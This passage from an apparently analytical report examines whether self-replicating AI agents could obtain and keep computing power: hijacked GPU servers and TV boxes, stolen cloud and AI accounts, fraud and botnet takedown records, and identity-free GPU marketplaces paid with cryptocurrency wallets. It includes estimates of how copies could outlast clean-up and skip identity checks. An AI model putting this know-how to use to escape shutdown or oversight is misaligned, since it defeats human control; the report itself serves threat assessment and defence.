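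Breaking in is becoming less of an obstacle. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3, the successor to the model in Anthropic's test, can build complete attacks without human help. That weakens the objection that the researchers made entry too easy, but it doesn't give the agent more GPU servers to break into.

### Whether the size of the weights gives an agent away

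Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* reports the objection that moving hundreds of gigabytes of weights uses a lot of resources and is easy to notice. The weights of Qwen3.5-122B are about 119 gigabytes. Uploading them would take more than a day over the slow home connection in the earlier example, but 16 minutes at one gigabit per second, a speed that many data centres exceed. Upload time is therefore a minor obstacle to copying between servers, although it is a serious one between homes.

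Air and colleagues answer the other half of the objection by arguing that organisations working with AI routinely move files of this size. This is fairly convincing, because those organisations also own most of the machines that could run the model. In some runs, the agent downloaded the public weights from the internet instead of copying them from the first machine, though nobody had suggested this. To the owner of a GPU server, that would look much like an employee installing a new model.

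Smaller models avoid much of the problem. A model with 8 billion parameters, compressed to the commonly used four bits per parameter, takes up about 4 gigabytes, roughly the size of a high-definition film. The Toronto worm avoided most transfers by installing only its scaffold on machines without a GPU. The scaffold then sent requests to a model running elsewhere.

Shrinking a model makes it less capable. Saxton put a model with 1 billion parameters, a 768-megabyte file, on the cheap computer that runs the lights in his house. He gave it three devices to control, and it tried to switch on a garage light that doesn't exist. This is an anecdote from one evening with a very small model, and slightly larger ones do much better. In Anthropic's tests, a model with 9 billion parameters got another model running on eight of nine types of hardware. 量子位 reports that passing notes from one generation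 of copies to the next raised the success rate of such installations from 45% to as much as 84%.

### How much computing power a stolen machine provides

An agent could also spread a larger model over several weak devices. Zhou and Freeman bought 15 Android TV boxes with 4 gigabytes of memory each, for about $55 apiece, and divided a model with 26 billion parameters among them. The researchers did this by hand, so the experiment tested the hardware and not an agent's skill. The model ran at 0.39 tokens per second (a token is a word or part of a word). At that speed, it takes 21 minutes to write a 500-token command or plan, and the model can produce about 34,000 tokens a day.

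An agent could still work like this if slow growth were acceptable. Zhou and Freeman expect a population on such devices to double over days, not hours. With a doubling time of three days, each copy would have to last more than 4.3 days, as in the earlier example. A copy on a TV box whose owner never looks at its software might well last that long. The record of criminal networks is better evidence on this than any of these experiments.

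Even large numbers of weak devices provide little computing power. 量子位 describes an estimate for Kimwolf, a botnet (a set of hijacked machines under common control) that peaked at more than two million devices, mostly TV boxes and cheap routers. Groups of 15 devices could together run about 133,000 copies of the model, with a combined output of 80,000 tokens per second, equal to that of 40 H100 GPUs. At the measured speed of 0.39 tokens per second per copy, the total would be about 52,000 tokens per second, closer to the output of 26 GPUs. At the rental prices Air and colleagues give, even 40 H100s would cost $100 to $160 an hour.

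Someone with a valid payment method and enough quota could rent GPUs equivalent to two million stolen TV boxes for less than $4,000 a day. The GPUs would also be more useful, because they could run a few fast agents, while the boxes could run only a huge number of very slow ones. The boxes' advantage is that they are dispersed, so no single company could switch them all off.

Stolen GPU servers would solve the speed problem, but few machines have suitable GPUs. In the Toronto network, five of the 33 machines did. In the main runs, the model ran entirely on a shared pool of GPUs that the researchers provided, which was never at risk. In a separate test by Guan and colleagues, the worm succeeded in setting up its model on a captured GPU machine in 69% of 32 attempts.

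Outside the test, the copies on weaker machines would stop working if the owners recovered every GPU server the worm was using. Guan and colleagues note that the copies can switch to another GPU server or break into a cleaned machine again, but both options require some working GPU to remain. The owners also have good reason to check their servers, because a GPU server that costs a dollar or more an hour is usually there to do a job, and its users will notice if a stranger's model has filled the memory. The owner of a TV box has much less reason to check, but the box is worth far less to an agent.

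### Where identity checks still matter

An agent that can use stolen machines does not have to pass the checks on renting computing power or pay the $24 a day that Segerie's GPU would cost. When it loses a machine, it must find and break into another, which takes time and a vulnerable target but no money.

An agent that takes over a machine still faces identity and payment checks when it needs something the machine doesn't contain. A hijacked TV box doesn't come with a bank account, and it can't run a model as capable as the ones leading companies sell. To use those models, the agent has to open an account with the company or steal one. Agents generally have to choose between weak machines and monitored ones. The main exception is a stolen cloud account, which can provide powerful hardware under a real customer's name.

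Identity checks therefore do little against a small, slow population of agents running on neglected devices, or against an agent that needs a GPU server for only a few hours. They remain a real obstacle to an agent that needs a large amount of computing power for months, because if it couldn't rent servers, it would have to keep replacing stolen ones as their owners took them back.

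## How human criminals fare against cloud and payment controls

Criminals have tried to get past cloud and payment controls with false identities for years, so they can serve as a reference class, a group of known cases for predicting how AI agents would fare. If people of modest skill routinely get cloud accounts and move money under false names, the controls alone won't stop an agent that is comparably good at the same tasks.

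Human criminals' success is evidence about AI agents only for the specific check they got past. A long record of getting past CAPTCHAs, for example, is little evidence about card approvals. The criminals must also have succeeded through abilities an agent shares, rather than through something like a home address or a relative with a bank account. Even then, a criminal who gets in provides evidence about p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, but not necessarily about L, how long the access lasts.

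### Four cases

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, investigated Automated Libra, a South African group that mined cryptocurrency on free cloud accounts. Its report, *PurpleUrchin Bypasses CAPTCHA and Steals Cloud Platform Resources*, gives figures on the group. In December 2023, Microsoft acted against Storm-1152, a group in Vietnam that it called the leading seller of fraudulent Microsoft accounts. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes criminals who steal access to AI models and resell it. In 2025, the US Department of Justice announced the sentence of Christina Chapman, an Arizona woman who had helped North Korean workers get remote jobs at American companies under false identities.

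| Case | Scale | Known duration | Earnings | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated Libra | More than 130,000 cloud accounts | August 2019 to at least November 2022 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Storm-1152 | About 750 million Microsoft accounts | August 2021 to December 2023, then January to July 2024 | Millions of dollars | Two court actions against its websites |
| One reseller of stolen AI access | Almost $1 million of model use charged to one victim | Unknown | About $60 a month per customer | Unknown |
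| The Chapman case | Jobs at 309 US companies, using 68 stolen identities | October 2020 to October 2023 | More than $17 million | A search of her home, then prison |

### Accounts that cost almost nothing

At its peak in November 2022, Automated Libra used ordinary scripts to open three to five GitHub accounts a minute, faster than the best rate in MuleRun's story. Unit 42 thinks the group probably chose GitHub because opening an account there had become easier. The group also had about 100,000 accounts on Heroku, which stopped offering free plans in November 2022, citing the effort it spent dealing with fraud and abuse.

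The reference-class argument is about as strong as it could be for this kind of account, because the sign-up checks failed for more than three years against software much less capable than a current AI agent.

The accounts were worth very little, however. Some had unpaid bills, which Unit 42 attributes to fake or stolen cards. One of the largest it found was $190, though it suspects that some balances it couldn't see were much larger. At the H100 prices above, $190 would rent an eight-GPU machine for six to nine and a half hours. Mining suited the group because it divides into small independent pieces that thousands of weak machines can work on separately. A large model is much harder to divide this way. And if a host gives every new customer a GPU quota of zero, opening 130,000 accounts there doesn't provide any GPUs.

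A scaffold-only agent could run on machines like these, so for such an agent Automated Libra is a worrying precedent.

Criminals can buy accounts instead of opening them. A group called Storm-1152 sold them in bulk, along with a service for getting past CAPTCHAs, and offered training videos and customer support like an ordinary internet business. If the "millions of dollars" it earned came to less than $10 million, it made under 1.4 cents for each account it created. Its customers included Scattered Spider, a gang known for extorting large companies.

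Microsoft attributes the volume to how quickly companies find and close fraudulent accounts, which forces criminals to keep buying more. After the first seizure, Microsoft saw sign-up traffic fall by about 60%, which closely matched the share of sign-ups it had been identifying as abusive and later suspending. In the terms used earlier, p was high and L was short, because the sign-up check let most of these customers in and a later check removed them.

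Taking down the seller had a large but temporary effect. Arkose Labs, a bot-detection company that worked with Microsoft on the case, saw the group rebuilding by late January 2024, less than two months after the court order. Microsoft filed a second suit that July, and CyberScoop's *Microsoft seizes domain used by Vietnamese group to sell fake accounts, services* reports that the replacement site was seized. The first version of the business had lasted much longer. According to *disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime*, Arkose Labs had detected the group in August 2021, more than two years before anyone seized its websites.

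The record of Storm-1152 covers only email addresses and CAPTCHA puzzles, so it doesn't show whether the group's customers could have passed a bank's checks or a live-camera ID check.

### Stolen access to AI models

A scaffold-only agent also needs a hosted model, and criminals now sell access to those too. They steal a company's login details or access keys and run models at its expense, or let paying customers do so. Sugue (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* that Google's investigation found fraudulent charges sometimes passed $100,000 in a day. In one case, the thieves made more than 500,000 requests to models in under eight hours. If each agent made one request every ten seconds, that rate would keep more than 170 agents running.

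The reseller in the table offered unlimited use of advanced models for about $60 a month, or $2 a day, a twelfth of what Segerie's GPU would cost. Bringing in $1 million would take almost 17,000 of these monthly payments, so the seller either had many customers or earned far less than its victim lost.

Other prices vary. Techzine reports discounts of 40% to 60% for an earlier campaign. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told the *Financial Times* about discounts of up to 97%, according to 龙 in *黑客盯上AI“金矿”*. At that discount, a $200 monthly subscription would cost $6. The discounts may be shrinking, since Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that average prices for stolen AI accounts more than doubled this year. Demand may be growing faster than supply, or good accounts may have become harder to steal or keep.

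Some sellers promise to replace an account for free if the AI company bans it. The buyer pays a fixed price, and the seller bears the cost of retries and short-lived accounts. Google reported in May 2026 that hackers were also registering accounts automatically and relying on free trials. Some pooled accounts from several AI companies so that one ban wouldn't interrupt their work.

The losses are real but probably easy to overcount. Google describes a victim with a bill of almost $1 million, Unit 42 reports nearly $1 million in charges from cases it handled, and *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) mentions an organisation that lost nearly $1 million. These accounts may describe three different victims or the same one. Kirk's other example, a software architect who received an unexpected bill for $25,000, may be closer to a typical loss. All three accounts come from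 companies that sell security products.

The trade is already affecting other crime. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre said in November that AI had made attacks cheaper, largely because hacking frameworks are widely available and attackers can combine them with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets a program use a hosted model.

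For the reference-class argument, this evidence is strong but indirect. The thieves used accounts whose owners had already passed the sign-up checks, and in Unit 42's cases a reseller put stolen keys to use within minutes. Better identity checks would not have helped, but a spending cap, which Google recommends, would have. According to Unit 42, many AI companies set no limit on use and bill later, so the victim may not notice until the money is gone.

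Buying from such a seller would be riskier for an agent than for a person. Unit 42 warns that resellers may pass customers' requests to an inferior model and may read what they send. A programmer who gets worse answers has wasted some money, but a scaffold-only agent relies on the purchased model for its reasoning, so a worse model makes the agent itself less capable, and it might not notice. If its messages contain the passwords to its server or cryptocurrency wallet, the seller can also take those.

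Resellers also depend on a few AI companies. Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) found that Xanthorox, an underground service that claimed to have its own independent model, relied on commercial ones. If those companies cut off a seller, all its customers lose access at once. Some hackers avoid this risk by running open-weight models themselves. Techzine reports that a group linked to China does this on servers it has broken into, so that no AI company can monitor it.

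### Jobs under stolen names

The North Korean workers are the best evidence that false identities can pass demanding checks. They applied for remote technology jobs as Americans, so they had to satisfy an employer's recruiters and payroll department and then do the work. The Justice Department's figures come to about $55,000 per company. The scheme lasted three years, far longer than a stolen AI key usually lasts.

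This is the kind of legal, skilled work that an agent might do for money, and an agent could hold several such jobs at once without getting tired. But the workers had help that an unsponsored agent would lack. Chapman received the employers' laptops and kept them running at her home so that the workers appeared to be in the United States. Investigators found more than 90 laptops there. The workers also had a government's support and, being human, could appear in video interviews. Chapman was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison, and future helpers would risk a similar sentence.

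Workers in the scheme also tried to get jobs at two US government agencies, where checks were stricter, and mostly failed. The case therefore supports the argument when an agent has a human accomplice and the employer screens lightly, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent acting alone.

### What the fraud statistics measure

National statistics give some indication of how often fraud fails, which individual cases can't. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, reported that in 2024 criminals stole about £722 million through unauthorised fraud, in which someone uses a victim's card or account without permission. Banks stopped another £1.45 billion. By value, about a third of the known attempts succeeded.

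A one-in-three chance of success would hardly stop an agent that can retry, since three independent attempts would give it a 70% chance of succeeding at least once. However, the one-in-three figure is a share of the money rather than of the attempts, and criminals who use stolen cards often fail for the same reason each time, for instance because the bank has already cancelled the card.

The European Central Bank and the European Banking Authority report that fraud made up about 0.03% of the value of card payments in the first half of 2023. Nearly all payments come from honest customers, so this share would be tiny even if every fraudulent payment went through. It shows that the card system can afford this level of fraud, but it doesn't measure how difficult fraud is to commit.

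Neither figure covers what happens after the cardholder disputes the charge, when the host loses the money and closes the account. A stolen card might pay for a few days or weeks of computing, but an agent that relied on stolen cards would need a steady supply of them, and the lifetime of each card would set an upper limit on its L.

Statistics on deepfakes in identity checks are much less useful, although this is the check most relevant to an agent without a body. In November 2024 the US Treasury's financial crimes unit, FinCEN, warned that banks had been reporting more suspected deepfakes since 2023, especially fake identity documents. It also said that criminals had opened accounts with identities apparently made by generative AI, and had laundered money through them. FinCEN gave no failure rate, and p for this check is very hard to measure because banks can report only the fakes they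 eventually notice.

### Where the comparison breaks down

A criminal usually starts with things an AI agent has to acquire. Even a criminal who does all their business under false names has a real name they can use to get a phone contract, a bank account and a place to receive post. They also know people, know which story will sound normal to support staff in their own country, and can turn up in person if a bank insists. Chapman's workers needed most of these advantages, while Automated Libra's scripts needed hardly any. The record of human criminals is therefore a good guide to how AI agents will do at free sign-ups, but a poor one for anything that depends on a person's presence.

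Agents also have advantages. A fraud that earns $10 a day isn't worth the trouble for a criminal who has to make a living, but it could be enough to support a scaffold-only agent with a cheap server and a $60 model subscription. Fear of prison keeps people from some frauds, but it may not deter an agent at all. Working around the clock is less of an advantage than it sounds, because criminals automated mass sign-ups long ago.

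The largest difference may be that copies of an agent tend to make the same choices. If 1,000 unrelated people each have a 5% chance of getting past a check, about 50 of them will. If 1,000 copies of one agent all make the same choices, they may all succeed or all fail. The average is still 50, but there is a 95% chance that none gets in. Copies could deliberately vary their approach, and a provider can't use the pattern until it notices it. Once it does, a single rule may remove them all. Speed can also expose them. Arkose Labs identified Storm-1152 because accounts were appearing faster and more efficiently than people could have created them.

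An agent that uses a hosted model also needs the model not to refuse the task, as the refusals at MuleRun showed. Human fraudsters face no comparable obstacle, nor does an agent running an open-weight model with its trained refusals removed.

The known cases are also a biased sample, and the bias runs in both directions. As with the published agent incidents, failed attempts mostly go unreported, which makes criminals look more successful than they are. But successful criminals whom investigators never found are missing too, which has the opposite effect. A careful fraudster who keeps one quiet cloud account and pays the bill on time would appear in no report. Nobody knows how many such people there are, but they are probably the closest human equivalent of an agent that only tries to keep running.

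### From small accounts to large GPU machines

The criminals in these cases mostly wanted access that was small, brief or both. But an agent that has to host a large model's weights needs one expensive machine for a long time. At the prices used above, eight H100s cost $14,400 to $23,000 a month. An order that size is big enough to justify human review, and providers often send large orders to sales staff who ask about the customer's business.

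Criminals have found it much easier to steal model access than GPUs of the same dollar value. A thief can run up $100,000 a day in model charges, enough to rent 130 to 200 of those eight-GPU machines, because AI companies often set no limit by default, while cloud companies limit GPUs tightly. Quotas seem to explain the difference, since a stolen identity works equally well for both.

In one intrusion that Google investigated, according to Mitchell, the intruder got into a company's cloud account, switched on its AI services and started some machines. To keep the work going, the intruder then had to ask for higher GPU quotas, even though the account belonged to an established customer. The report doesn't include the cloud provider's response. A quota request also creates a record that the account's real owner may see.

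Criminals can avoid the quota by breaking into a company's own GPU servers. Hultquist points out that the best time to hide there is just after a company has installed its AI hardware, when a sudden jump in use looks normal. At least for the first few weeks, this weakens the earlier expectation that owners of GPU servers would quickly notice an intruder.

None of these cases involves a criminal who rented large GPU machines for months under a false identity. That may be because the controls work, or because few criminals have wanted to. Miners could use cheaper hardware, and people who want a powerful model can buy stolen access to one. The most successful operation, the North Korean scheme, brought in about $470,000 a month, enough to rent 20 to 32 eight-GPU machines if a provider had granted the quota.

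## What botnet takedowns show about keeping copies running

Once an agent has a machine, whether its population grows depends on how long each copy lasts (L). For hijacked machines, the best evidence on L comes from botnets, because police and technology companies have spent nearly two decades trying to shut them down and have sometimes counted the infected machines that remained. These coordinated takedowns can cut a botnet off from its owners within days, but cleaning the machines takes far longer. That difference matters because AI agents might not need an owner to keep running.

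### How a takedown works

Every machine in a botnet runs a small program, the client, which contacts a control server for orders such as sending spam or flooding a website with traffic. The client usually finds the server by looking up a domain name, so the botnet's operators can replace the server without touching the infected machines. But anyone who takes over the domains and servers can cut the operators off from all of the infected machines at once.

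Investigators need court orders for this, often in several countries, and they try to act everywhere on the same day so that the owners can't move whatever hasn't been seized. In March 2026, US investigators seized domains and virtual servers belonging to four botnets, Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad, while Canadian and German police moved against the people running them. In *Authorities disrupt world’s largest IoT DDoS botnets responsible for record breaking attacks* (2026), the Justice Department thanks 20 companies and other private organisations for their help, including AWS, Google and PayPal.

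Defenders can also point a seized domain at their own server, called a sinkhole. The infected machines keep connecting, but they no longer receive commands from criminals. Each connection also reveals the machine's internet address, so defenders can count the infections and tell internet providers which customers to warn. A sinkhole leaves the malware in place, so someone still has to remove it.

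With a court's permission, defenders can sometimes remove malware remotely. When the FBI took down Qakbot in August 2023, it redirected the botnet's traffic to its own servers, which told the infected computers to download an uninstaller. Phillips (2026) reports in *Justice Department strips malware blamed for US cyberattacks, seizes web domains* that, in a smaller operation, US authorities directly removed Gootloader, malware linked to ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, from more than 100 servers.

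Arrests and seizures of money make it harder for a botnet's owners to rebuild. The FBI took about $8.6 million in cryptocurrency from Qakbot's operators. Governments also sanction "bulletproof" hosts, companies that rent servers to criminals and ignore complaints about them. The United States sanctioned the Russian host Aeza in July 2025. In November, it also sanctioned a new British company that, according to the US Treasury, Aeza was using to get around the sanctions. An AI agent that ordinary hosts keep banning might well end up at a bulletproof host. Sanctions probably make these hosts more expensive and less reliable, but don't get rid of them.

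### What happened to seven botnets or groups of botnets

The botnets in the table had different uses. Conficker was a worm that spread between Windows computers, and GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords. Emotet and Qakbot gave other criminals, including ransomware gangs, access to infected computers. 911 S5 rented out home internet connections, so a fraudster's traffic seemed to come from an ordinary household. The four botnets from March 2026 consisted mostly of devices such as cameras, routers and video recorders, and the botnets' operators sold attacks on websites.

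XCPE is the most recent case. Krebs (2026), in *Tech Firms Dismantle Botnet That Turned 1.3M TV Boxes Into Proxies*, reports that the Chinese manufacturer Videostrong sold Android TV boxes that loaded malware when first switched on. Like the operators of 911 S5, the botnet's operators rented out their victims' connections.

The US Justice Department reported the sizes of GameOver Zeus, Emotet, Qakbot, 911 S5 and the four botnets from March 2026. The count of surviving Conficker infections comes from *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015), a study of sinkhole records.

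| Botnet | Size | Active before the main action | Main action | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conficker | Early estimates of 9 to 15 million computers | About three months, from November 2008 | From February 2009, a coalition blocked or registered the domains it would use | The owners abandoned it, but nearly a million machines were still infected six years later |
| GameOver Zeus | 500,000 to 1 million computers | September 2011 to June 2014 | Police and companies redirected the machines to a substitute server | A new variant appeared within weeks but never grew as large; the alleged leader stayed free |
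| Emotet | 1.6 million computers over about ten months | 2014 to January 2021 | Police seized servers, sent out a removal program and arrested suspects in Ukraine | Back in November 2021 |
| Qakbot | More than 700,000 computers | 2008 to August 2023 | The FBI sent out an uninstaller and seized cryptocurrency | New Qakbot emails by December 2023; US prosecutors say the leader's attacks went on until 2025 |
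| 911 S5 | More than 19 million internet addresses over its lifetime | 2014 to July 2022, then a revival from 2023 | In May 2024, police arrested the alleged administrator and seized servers and domains; the US imposed sanctions | No known return |
| Aisuru, Kimwolf, JackSkid and Mossad | More than 3 million devices together | For Kimwolf, about five months from October 2025 | Seizures in March 2026, with action against operators | Long-term effect unclear |
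| XCPE | More than 1.3 million TV boxes | Unknown | In November 2026, Google and partners took down its domains and servers | Too recent to judge |

The sizes are not directly comparable. 911 S5's figure counts internet addresses over eight years, and one computer can use many addresses in that time. Emotet's figure counts every computer infected at some point between April 2020 and January 2021, which may be far more than it controlled on any one day. Ben Brundage, whose company Synthient helped with the XCPE takedown, told Krebs that the figure of 1.3 million for XCPE was "highly conservative".

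As with the fraud cases, the table leaves out botnets that drew little attention, because every botnet in it became large or harmful enough for someone to organise an operation against it.

### What helps a botnet survive

Central control makes a botnet easy to run and seize, but investigators also disrupted GameOver Zeus, which was decentralised. Its machines passed orders to one another and used domains as a backup channel. Investigators took over both channels, so the machines reported to a substitute server instead of the gang. Even without a central server, the machines depended on one another for information and on a few people for orders.

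*Marked for Disruption* (2021), which examines how malware networks change after takedowns, describes an earlier study in which most takedowns had little effect after six weeks and those that included seizures worked best in the long run. The 2021 paper also warns that operators who escape prosecution may bring a botnet back in a tougher form.

Emotet fits that warning. Its gang lost its servers and infected machines, but the botnet returned within ten months, spreading at first through computers that another botnet already controlled. 911 S5 also came back once, under a new name, while its alleged administrator was free, and hasn't been known to return since his arrest. But a free operator doesn't guarantee a comeback, since GameOver Zeus didn't recover even though its alleged leader was never arrested.

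Takedowns work partly by frightening people. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of a global operation against services that sell attacks on websites, found that people saw the trade as riskier afterwards and that the services became less popular. Even so, it expresses doubt that takedowns alone are enough in the long term. AI agents would probably be harder to scare, though their human customers or helpers might not be.

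A botnet also needs a steady supply of vulnerable devices, and a takedown doesn't reduce that supply unless someone fixes them. Kimwolf spread through a weakness in services that rent out home internet connections. After Synthient published details of the weakness in January 2026, dozens of those services patched their networks. Krebs on Security (2026) credits this with breaking Kimwolf into much smaller pieces, but reports that by March several other botnets had copied its method and were competing for the same devices.

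XCPE gained new machines as people bought the boxes from shops with the malware already installed, so no one had to break into them. Google says it has now fixed the weakness that let the manufacturer install the malware, and it has cut ties with the company. These steps may matter more than the seizures, which did not stop new boxes from arriving infected.

The harm a botnet does also seems to matter, but mostly when victims can see where it comes from. The four botnets seized in March launched attacks of up to about 30 terabits per second, a record, and some hit the US Defense Department's network. Kimwolf lasted about five months. Criminals using 911 S5 did far more financial damage, including an estimated $5.9 billion in fraudulent unemployment claims, yet the service ran for eight years. Its victims could see the false claims but not the home computers they had passed through. Conficker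 did little visible damage for a worm that had infected millions of computers, but it still drew a response, which shows that size alone can be enough.

A population of AI agents that supported itself with ordinary programming work might attract even less attention than the 911 S5 botnet did, unless it had to keep breaking into machines to replace the ones it lost.

### What changes when the client can think

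Running a model makes an infected device easier to spot. A botnet client typically takes up a few megabytes at most and leaves the device working normally. Zhou and Freeman spread a 26-billion-parameter model over 15 TV boxes. At four bits per parameter, it would take up 13 gigabytes, or nearly a gigabyte on each box. That is roughly a quarter of the box's memory, and the processor has to work hard as well. The owner may only notice that films stutter, but an internet provider or the manufacturer could look for the same unusual pattern across thousands of homes.

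Larger models make the problem much worse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, mentions estimates of more than 5 trillion parameters for some leading models. At two bytes per parameter, a model of that size needs at least 10 terabytes of memory, enough to fill at least 16 machines with eight H100s each. At full load, those machines would draw about 160 kilowatts. Nobody could hide that much hardware in a home, and a data centre operator would bill someone for running it.

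In return, the agent can repair itself. A botnet client that loses its control server usually keeps waiting for orders, but an agent could look for another way to reach the rest of the population, or carry on alone. The Toronto worm can also learn of new weaknesses without an operator. Guan and colleagues report that it used public security notices to exploit three flaws disclosed after its model's training had ended.

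Nicolas Papernot, who led the Toronto team, says in eNCA's *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026) that this kind of worm can also exploit careless settings and reused passwords, which no software update will fix. He adds that a human still launches it. That person can be arrested, as a botnet's owner can, but an arrest may no longer stop the copies.

Anthropic's Zhou and Freeman go further, writing that a replicator on household devices would be hard to shut down "since there’s no centralized point to shut off". Guan and colleagues make the same claim about their worm, whose reasoning is spread over the GPU machines it has captured. If they are right, seizing domains and redirecting traffic would achieve little, because the copies would run without outside commands.

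This is plausible, with some qualifications, for an agent that carries its own weights. GameOver Zeus had no central server either, and investigators got in through the links between its machines. Copies that share information, share GPU servers or split a model between them also depend on such links. If a model needs 15 machines to produce each word, defenders can stop it by blocking the traffic between them. An agent might notice a false message that would fool a botnet client, but it can't use reasoning to replace a missing part of its own model.

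For scaffold-only copies, the model company is a central point of failure, much like a botnet's control server. A single wallet holding all their savings is another, because if an exchange freezes the funds when the copies try to spend them, none of the copies can pay its bills.

Cutting off the copies' shared resources would also be simpler than finding every infected device. Cleaning up individual devices requires reaching their owners, which has mostly been hard. *Assessing the Aftermath* notes that many home and office routers in the VPNFilter botnet were still compromised two years after authorities disrupted it. Asghari and colleagues found that national clean-up programmes had no visible effect on the Conficker worm. People seemed to be removing it even more slowly than they were replacing computers that ran Windows XP, an operating system from 2001.

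### Can defenders clean faster than the copies spread?

Sceptics reasonably reply to Anthropic that defenders might remove copies faster than they spread, because slow copies give defenders time and copies that fill a device's memory give them something to look for. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, was unimpressed by the experiment with TV boxes and saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) also quotes Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, who thinks a system spread over many devices without a central service might be difficult to contain.

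The record of GameOver Zeus allows a rough test of this reply. About six weeks after the takedown began, the Justice Department told a court that internet providers and victims had reduced the number of infected computers by 31%. If they cleaned machines at a constant rate, an infection lasted on average

L = 42 / −ln(1 − 0.31) ≈ 113 days.

The GameOver Zeus clean-up removed less than 1% of infections a day, with help from police, internet providers and security companies. Under the growth condition L > 1.44T, a population that could still copy itself would have kept growing despite that clean-up if it doubled in less than about 78 days without any clean-up. In the earlier example of copies on TV boxes that double every three days, defenders would have to bring L below 4.3 days by removing about 21% of the copies every day.

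So cleaning machines one owner at a time would be about 26 times too slow. Cleaning TV boxes could be even slower, because most have no antivirus software and few owners would know what to do with a warning. But the GameOver Zeus computers were already harmless during this clean-up. Asghari and colleagues suspect that some internet providers ignored Conficker for the same reason. An active population of AI agents would presumably get more urgent treatment.

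But the calculation assumes that a copy runs on one machine. A copy spread over 15 machines stops working as soon as it loses one, unless it can find a replacement. If owners clean their machines independently and each infection lasts 113 days on average, the copy will lose one of its 15 after about 7.5 days. The population could still grow, but it would take about a week to double instead of three days. If the average infection lasted less than 65 days, the population would shrink.

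Defenders would then have to work less than twice as fast as they did against GameOver Zeus, which seems achievable. Spare boxes would protect a copy against losing individual boxes, but the agent would have to capture the spares too and couldn't use them for new copies. People also unplug their TV boxes, which could interrupt a copy as effectively as a clean-up.

A model small enough to fit on one device doesn't have this weakness. The reply to Anthropic is therefore strongest for today's models on today's cheapest devices, and it gets weaker as models shrink or household devices get more memory.

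Defenders don't have to rely on owners, though. A manufacturer can send an update to all its devices, and an internet provider can block a kind of traffic for millions of customers. These measures work best when most infected devices are alike. They would be less effective against copies on a mixture of devices, many of them from manufacturers that have stopped issuing updates or, as with XCPE, installed the malware themselves.

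Defenders can also slow the copying instead of shortening L. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that segmenting networks, cancelling stolen passwords, isolating infected machines and patching would still interrupt an adaptive worm's spread. If such measures stretched the doubling time from three days to 30, copies would have to last more than 43 days, rather than 4.3, for the population to grow. Guan and colleagues suggest adapting their worm to find and repair weak machines before an attacker reaches them. Defenders could do this on networks they own. But repairing a stranger's TV box without permission is illegal in many countries, so they would need a court's approval, as the FBI did with Qakbot.

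Even a fast clean-up would probably miss some devices. Conficker's leftover infections were tolerable because its owners could no longer give it new abilities. An agent that survived on a few missed devices might find another way to spread, so defenders would have to keep cleaning devices for years.

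## GPU marketplaces and cryptocurrency payments that ask for no identity

Conventional hosts check who their customers are partly to make sure they get paid. On a permissionless marketplace, anyone with a cryptocurrency wallet can rent computing power without identifying themselves. An agent with money could use one to skip most sign-up checks without having to break into anyone's machine.

### From order to running machine

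Akash is a marketplace where independent data centres rent out ordinary processors and GPUs. It records orders and leases on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain together. Akash Network's *Deployments & Lifecycle* describes a rental from start to finish.

The customer writes a file listing the software to run, the hardware it needs and the highest price they will pay. They submit it with a deposit of at least 5 ACT, credits worth about a dollar each. The deposit goes into an escrow account, which holds the money and pays it out by fixed rules.

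The order stays open for about five minutes. Data centres with suitable machines usually bid within two minutes, and they must pay a deposit with each bid. Accepting a bid creates a lease that fixes the price and reserves the hardware. The customer then sends detailed instructions directly to the data centre, which downloads the software as a container (a package with everything a program needs to run) and typically starts it within a minute.

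From then on, the escrow account pays the data centre about every six seconds. The lease ends when the customer closes it, the data centre closes it or the money runs out. In the last case the containers stop immediately. One bid in Akash's example is 0.0085 ACT per six-second payment, at which the minimum deposit would last 59 minutes. (The example's own total for an eight-hour lease, 4.25 ACT, is ten times too low.)

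This process involves no name, phone number or quota. Customers without cryptocurrency can pay by card, which subjects them to the bank's checks, but customers with a funded wallet don't need to. Sellers get more scrutiny than customers because independent auditors verify which hardware each data centre has, according to Akash Network's *Architectural Overview*.

The data centres can serve strangers largely because payment is held in escrow. A data centre that is paid every six seconds, from a deposit it can see, has much less to lose from a dishonest customer than a company that bills later or accepts cards. It may still worry about complaints and blocklists, as Hetzner does.

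Akash says that data centres rarely close a lease. If a data centre does close one, the customer gets the unspent money back and can place a new order at once, so an agent would lose a few minutes and any work it hadn't saved elsewhere. A shared list of banned wallets wouldn't help much, because the agent could create a new wallet for free. In the terms used earlier, p is close to 1 for a small server, and L depends mainly on how long the agent can pay.

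### A wallet without a bank

A self-custodial wallet is essentially a secret key, a very large random number that any computer can generate instantly. A calculation turns the key into a public address that others can send money to. To make a payment, the owner signs a message with the key, and the computers that run the network check that the signature is valid and the address holds enough money. They don't check who or what signed it, so an agent can open any number of wallets without anyone's approval.

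Nobody can reverse a cryptocurrency payment, which protects the seller but makes theft permanent. The data centre that runs an agent's software controls the machine, so a dishonest one might be able to copy the key to the agent's wallet and empty it. Some processors have protected areas that hide a program's data even from the machine's owner, though these have known weaknesses.

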